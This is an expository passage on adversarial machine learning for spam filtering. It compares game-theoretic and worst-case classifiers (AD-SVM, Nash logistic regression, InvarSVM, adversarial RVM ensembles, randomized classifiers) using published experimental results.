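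This realism makes training harder because the logistic version is generally not convex, so a solver may find only a local optimum. AD-SVM training, by contrast, always has a single best value.

Brückner and Scheffer tested the classifiers on real mail from a later period instead of simulated attacks. For each of four e-mail collections, they trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 and divided the rest into 20 chronological batches. They scored each classifier by its F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that are spam. The table shows the number of batches, out of 80, in which one method was significantly better or worse than another.

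| Method | Wins–losses against ordinary SVM | Against worst-case game | Against invariance-trained SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | 50–8 | – | 10–39 |
| Invariance-trained SVM | 64–2 | 39–10 | – |
| Linear-loss game | 54–6 | 46–17 | 23–20 |
| Logistic-loss game | 69–6 | 48–9 | 30–18 |
| Nash logistic regression | 72–0 | 57–2 | 40–6 |

The worst-case game is a zero-sum version of their model with a limit on distance. The invariance-trained SVM extends Globerson and Roweis's work and is also zero-sum, but it guards against rescaled features. In Nash logistic regression, the two players choose at the same time, and each choice is the best response to the other.

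Models that give the attacker its own goals clearly beat the worst-case game. But the invariance-trained SVM, which also prepares for the worst case, did almost as well as the linear-loss game. The results therefore depended heavily on which changes each model allowed the attacker to make, and not only on whether it trained for the worst case.

The results also don't prove that the games predicted what spammers would do. Brückner and Scheffer chose the penalty ρ by cross-validation on the old mail, which contained no reactions to the new filters. The games' advantage over an ordinary SVM was greatest with small training sets, so part of it may have come from better regularisation.

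### What the defender has to know

A defender who models an attacker's goals has to know what they are. Brückner and Scheffer's solution is the best choice only if the attacker minimises the assumed costs. Li and Vorobeychik likewise assume that the defender knows how attackers respond to any classifier. They treat each malicious training example as the one its attacker would ideally send, and penalise departures from it.

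Assuming the wrong value of ρ can have serious consequences. In the two-point example, a defender who assumes ρ = 2 puts the boundary at −0.5. If ρ is actually 0.5, the malicious point moves by 2 instead of 0.5 and lands on the benign point's original position.

Worst-case training needs fewer assumptions. As long as the attacker stays within the limits, the loss on the training points can't exceed the worst case, whatever the attacker is trying to achieve. This bound also covers irrational attackers, and Zhou and colleagues warn in their survey that human opponents can be highly unpredictable. But the defender must still choose the limits, and an attacker who goes beyond them can do just as much damage as one whose costs the defender misjudged.

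The two approaches are closer than they look. In the zero-sum version of their game, Brückner and Scheffer rewrite the penalty for changing a message as a limit on how much it can change. A defender can also model an attacker that has both a goal and a limit. Benfield and colleagues did this with their 2025 text classifiers, requiring the attacker to keep each message similar to the original.

Li and Vorobeychik's work is especially relevant to filters that record only whether a word is present. In the Stackelberg model above, features can take any value, so the model can produce a message that contains 0.4 of a word. Li and Vorobeychik search only over valid messages, and include attackers who replace a word with a synonym. They find the best linear classifier by mixed-integer programming, which is slow because some variables must be whole numbers.

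They also offer a faster method, which trains a classifier, finds the messages that would evade it, adds them to the training data and repeats. If the process converges, it minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack. In their experiments, the faster method did nearly as well as the exact one, and their approach remained effective when the real attackers differed from the assumed ones.

### The TREC 2007 comparison

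*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* tested what happens when attackers don't behave as the defender assumed. It compared four linear classifiers on spam:

- an ordinary SVM
- InvarSVM, the invariance-trained SVM, here guarding against changes to up to K features
- NashSVM, in which defender and attacker choose at the same time
- RNashSVM, a new version of NashSVM in which both players choose probability distributions instead of fixed weights and fixed changes.

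The data came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 75,419 e-mails from April to July 2007, about two-thirds of them spam. The researchers kept 1,000 words as features and recorded only whether each word was present. They trained on 1,000 of the first 5,000 messages, tested on about 2,000 of the next 5,000, and averaged the results over five runs.

The simulated attacker knew the exact weights and could add or remove a set number of words, starting with those with the largest weights. The score was the share of spam caught with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1% of legitimate mail, so no classifier could gain just by lowering its threshold. This test was much harder than the one in the 2012 AD-SVM paper.

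Without an attack, all four classifiers did very well. As the attacker changed more words, only InvarSVM and RNashSVM held up better than the ordinary SVM. The paper attributes this to their more even weights, which forced the attacker to change more words. The researchers tuned every classifier, including the ordinary SVM's C, for the best average detection under attack on separate validation data. Stronger regularisation alone was therefore not enough to match the two robust methods.

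NashSVM's result is striking because, in Brückner and Scheffer's tests, Nash logistic regression beat the ordinary SVM in 72 batches and lost in none. It even had a slight advantage on TREC 2007, where most methods performed about the same. The results probably differ because a Nash model assumes that the attacker can't see the classifier before choosing, while the simulated attacker could. A filter that does well on later mail may therefore still fail against someone who has studied it.

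The same paper reports a similar pattern for malicious PDF files, where the attacker could only add content. InvarSVM and RNashSVM were much more robust but caught slightly fewer malicious files without an attack. On handwritten digits, NashSVM did improve on the ordinary SVM, so no method ranked the same on every kind of data.

The comparison did not include an AD-SVM. Free-range training tends to concentrate an AD-SVM's weight on fewer features, so an attacker who can change only a few words might do better against that model than against InvarSVM.

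### The relevance vector machine ensemble

Later in 2012, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham used a relevance vector machine (RVM) instead. An RVM compares each new point with the training points and gives the probability that the new point is malicious. Most training points get zero weight, so the classifier depends on only a few of them. Unlike an AD-SVM, an RVM can draw curved boundaries.

The similarity between points x_i and x_j is

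exp(−Σ_k η_k (x_ik − x_jk)²),

where η_k sets how much a difference in feature k matters. If η_k is close to zero, the classifier treats the two points as if they had the same value for that feature, which is also what an attacker achieves by copying the value. During training, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly adjust the η_k to make the malicious training points look less malicious, then refit the weights to compensate. They train several such RVMs and let them vote.

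This method sets no explicit limit on the attack. The attack's strength depends on the size and number of the adjustments, which are harder to interpret than C_f or C_δ. The paper also gives two conflicting rules for choosing which RVMs may vote. Both compare the average uncertainty on malicious points, u₊, with that on benign points, u₋, but the text requires u₊ < ρu₋, while the published algorithm requires ρu₊ < u₋. (This ρ is a threshold, not the penalty on a change.) At the paper's setting of ρ = 0.67, u₊ must be below 0.67u₋ under the text's rule, but only below about 1.5u₋ under the algorithm's.

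The table gives the percentage of errors on the two spam collections at each strength of the simulated attack.

| Data and classifier | f_attack = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, adversarial RVM | 31.6 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 34.4 | 38.1 |
| Spambase, ordinary RVM | 38.8 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Spambase, SVM | 36.4 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| Spambase, one-class SVM | 31.3 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.1 |
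| Web spam, adversarial RVM | 24.3 | 29.3 | 33.7 | 49.5 | 58.7 |
| Web spam, ordinary RVM | 23.6 | 31.7 | 45.4 | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| Web spam, SVM | 27.3 | 47.3 | 56.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Web spam, one-class SVM | 31.6 | 56.3 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 60.0 |

On Spambase, the one-class SVM led the adversarial RVM by at most 1.2 percentage points. On web spam, it had the highest error rate of the four classifiers up to f_attack = 0.5, so its advantage under mild attacks was not general.

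The Spambase results are poor for every classifier. A filter that blocks nothing would have an error rate of 39.4%, and the ordinary SVM was only three points better than that under the mildest attack. The web-spam results are more convincing. At f_attack = 0.5, the adversarial RVM's error rate was almost 12 points below the ordinary RVM's, which suggests that the simulated attacks during training helped. But at 0.7 and above, every classifier did worse than one that labels every page spam, which would be wrong 39.4% of the time.

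The paper gives no results for unaltered spam, so it doesn't show how much this robustness hurts performance on clean data. At f_attack = 0.1, the adversarial RVM was 0.7 points worse than the ordinary one on web spam but about 7 points better on Spambase.

### Choosing a classifier at random

An AD-SVM prepares for one strength of attack, but a real filter faces some attackers who change their messages heavily and others who barely change them. The survey by Zhou and colleagues describes a nested game that Zhou and Kantarcioglu proposed for this situation in 2016. The defender first solves a Stackelberg game against each type of attacker, which produces one classifier per type. The defender then solves a second game against all the types together to find the probability of using each classifier, and draws one at random with those probabilities for each decision.

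Suppose one filter has a loss of 2 when spammers pad their messages and 10 when they misspell words, while another has losses of 10 and 2. A defender who always uses the same filter can lose 10, because spammers will switch to the tactic it handles badly. Choosing between the filters by coin toss for each message gives an expected loss of 6 whichever tactic the spammers use. This holds even if they know the odds, as long as they can't tell which filter will handle a particular message.

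Randomness helps here only because the spammers can switch tactics. If 80% of them could only pad and the rest could only misspell, always using the first filter would give an average loss of 3.6, compared with 6 for a coin flip. The defender therefore needs to know how common each type of attacker is and how each would respond, which is more information than an AD-SVM requires. Finding the best probabilities is also computationally intractable in general.

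Later work extends the idea to neural networks that classify images. *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* (2024) concludes that the nested game is useful for making these networks more robust against several attackers. The thesis *Adversarial training for machine learning classifiers against multiple adversaries* also uses the nested game. Its reported improvement on CIFAR-10, from 64.72% to 66.18% accuracy under attack after one pass through the training data, comes from a new training method for a single attacker, so it does not measure the benefit of choosing at random.

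A defender could build a simple randomized classifier by choosing at random among AD-SVMs trained with different values of C_f or C_δ. It would suit spam filtering better than intrusion detection, because blocking half of a spammer's messages is still useful, but an intruder may need to succeed only once. If the random choice lets a particular attack through half the time, an intruder who can try it five times has about a 97% chance of getting in.
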